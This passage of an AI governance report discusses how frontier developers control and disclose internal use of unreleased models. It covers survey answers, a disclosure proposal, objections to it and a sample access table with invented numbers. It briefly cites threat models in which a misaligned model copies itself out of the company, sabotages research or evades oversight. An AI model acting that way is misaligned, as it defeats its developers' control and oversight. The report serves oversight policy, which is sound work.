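- Anthropic's policy includes its plan for central logs. It mentions stricter controls, such as dividing staff into compartments and enforcing usage rules against everyone up to the chief executive, only as recommendations for the whole industry.
- OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misaligned models for "large-scale internal deployment" once a model reaches its High level of cyber capability.
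- Google DeepMind's framework requires it to consider high-risk internal deployments once a model reaches a set level of stealth and situational awareness, meaning the ability to evade oversight and to recognise its own circumstances.
- Meta promises regular assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use and will give authorities a summary "as appropriate".

OpenAI's rule depends on the scale of internal use, so the company must have some way to judge that scale, whether or not it counts people.

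The Future of Life Institute's survey for its Index has three questions about internal deployment, none of them about how many people have access. The survey distinguishes broad deployment, where many teams can use a model for normal work, from development access for specific teams. Five of the nine companies completed it, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The table combines their answers with the Index's findings from public documents.

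| Developer | Outside safety tests before or after broad internal use? | Controls on internal use |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Not specified | Depend on the product, the classifier, the type of harm and the use |
| OpenAI | After | Automated monitoring of all standard internal coding agents |
| Google DeepMind | Not specified | Extra safeguards if its risk assessment calls for them |
| Meta | Before | Regular assessment of risk from internal use |
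| Z.ai | Commissioned no outside tests | Filters, 30-day logs, automated analysis and live monitoring, with lighter requirements than for public release |
| xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral | No answer | No public plan found |

OpenAI's explanation of its answer comes close to the trusted-insider argument. It said that high cyber capability makes internal deployment a concern, "not because of misuse" by staff but because a misaligned model might copy itself out of the company or sabotage research. A year earlier, OpenAI had told the Future of Life Institute (2025) only that models at its Critical level would need additional safeguards during development. It now treats internal use as risky at a lower level of capability.

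Only one of the safeguards that companies could select in the survey concerns who has access. It gives access to helpful-only models only to staff who apply with a legitimate research need, and only for a limited time. Z.ai, a Chinese developer then called Zhipu AI, selected it in 2025 but not in 2026. That may reflect a change in policy or just a different employee filling in the form. xAI said in 2025 that it had no formal risk management requirements for internal deployments, and didn't respond in 2026.

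The institute recommends that OpenAI assess the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the Index doesn't reflect the alignment tests that OpenAI later required before staff could use GPT-6 Astra. The survey question was about external tests, and these were OpenAI's own.

### The April 2026 proposal

In April 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed a list of facts that developers should disclose about the models they use internally. It covers the models' capabilities, how staff use them, the safeguards and the company's governance. Under governance, developers should disclose approximately how many employees have access, their level of seniority and any tiered restrictions.

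They say including access helps outsiders assess the risk from insiders and shows how concentrated control over powerful systems is. A high number of users suggests more insider risk, while a low one suggests more concentrated power. Users' seniority helps in interpreting the number, because fifty users could be a research team testing a model or the company's entire leadership.

Charnock and colleagues also argue for disclosure in general. They cite research in which employees performed better when they expected an audit, and they argue that outsiders can check later claims against a published record. For example, if a company described its users as a small group and then reported several thousand, the count would let outsiders check that description.

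The proposal by Charnock and colleagues doesn't quite cover the people this report counts. It defines an internally deployed model by the work it does, such as AI research, model training or evaluation, whether or not the public can also use it. By that definition, an engineer who writes training code with a public version of Claude would be using an internally deployed model, but a salesperson who drafts emails with an unreleased model might not be. The proposal's list also covers only employees, so it would leave out vendors' data workers and partner staff.

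Access isn't among the four items they would prioritise if developers objected to the whole list. Those are the model behaviours that a developer watches for, the gap between internal and public capabilities, the safeguards, and the share of changes to the training process that an expert reviews. They chose these because they offer a large benefit with little burden or risk. They explain why each of the four qualifies, but not why they left out access. A rough count of people with access seems easier to produce than some of the chosen items, since a developer already needs a list of permissions to decide who can log in.

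### Trade secrets, security and other objections

Developers could object that publishing the number of users would reveal their plans. If the number jumps from 50 to 3,000 in a quarter, rivals will guess that a new model has reached general internal use. Charnock and colleagues raise the same worry about disclosing a company's computing power and the origins of its models. They suggest sharing sensitive information with auditors and regulators first and publishing it after a short delay.

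Publishing user counts after a delay would work well for a model that is close to release. Rivals would have learned little from a count of Mythos Preview's users on 31 March 2026 if it had been published three months later, because Anthropic had announced the model by then. For models with no release date, the developer could publish one combined figure for all its unreleased models without naming any of them.

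The security objection is stronger. If a company announces that 20 people can copy its model weights, a foreign intelligence service learns how small a group it has to identify, bribe or threaten. Charnock and colleagues would leave details such as which employees have access out of public reports and send them to regulators through the secure channels that auditors already use. For the top tier, companies could publish a range such as "fewer than 50" to conceal the exact number. The objection is much weaker for lower tiers, because knowing that 3,000 employees can chat with a model does little to help a spy choose a target.

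Compulsory disclosure could discourage a company from examining itself too closely, since it would have to publish what it found. A company could also excuse its own weak controls by pointing to a rival's weaker ones. Neither seems a serious problem when the disclosure is the number of people with access. That number exists whether or not anyone looks for it, and a company that cites a rival's higher number has at least published its own.

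The hardest problem is verifying what developers disclose. Charnock and colleagues concede that a developer could understate its risks if nobody outside can check. They think developers have little incentive to mislead, because a written record can later expose a false claim. That may be too optimistic for the number of people with access, which only the developer can see, but outside checks like METR's would help.

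They recommend a new report whenever internal use changes significantly, and at least every 90 days. At a company growing as fast as Anthropic, staff numbers rise about 28% in 90 days, so a quarterly count would still be a fair guide when the next one arrived.

### The smallest useful disclosure

A developer could disclose who has access in a single table. The example below shows access at an invented developer on 30 June, with made-up numbers.

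| People who… | Employees | Data workers at vendors | Outside testers | Partner staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could use an unreleased model on 30 June | 2,900 | 6,400 | 85 | 1,750 |
| Could use one at any time since 1 April | 3,050 | 15,200 | 310 | 1,900 |
| Could run one as an agent on 30 June | 2,600 | 0 | 60 | 1,750 |
| Could use one with safeguards off on 30 June | 140 | 300 | 60 | 0 |
| Could copy the weights of one on 30 June | fewer than 50 | 0 | 0 | fewer than 50 |
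| **Who approves each person** | The developer | The vendor | The developer | The partner |

The developer would add a total for the first row that counts each person once, here about 11,000 people. The first row counts people who have access at the same time, and the second gives the cumulative count. The two differ most for data workers, because they come and go. The last row shows who vets people for access. In this example, the developer has approved fewer than a third of the people who can use its unreleased models.

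A few rules would keep different developers' tables comparable:

- Less filtered versions of public models count as unreleased.
- The table counts people with permission, whether or not they have logged in.
- Everyone who can send requests through a shared account or a shared agent counts separately.
- People who can retrain a model count as having safeguards off, because retraining can remove its refusals.
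- Each person counts once in a cell, however many models they can use.

The employee column should take little work to fill in after the first time. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the burden of their proposal to come at the start, when a company has to inventory its internal models. Vendors and partners would have to supply their own figures, because a developer may see only an organisation's account and not the people who use it. The developer could make supplying these figures a condition of access, as Anthropic did with its security requirements for the partners it added in June 2026.

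An embedded evaluator, such as the METR team at Anthropic, could check the employee column against the company's permission records. The partner column would be harder to check because the partners keep their own user lists.
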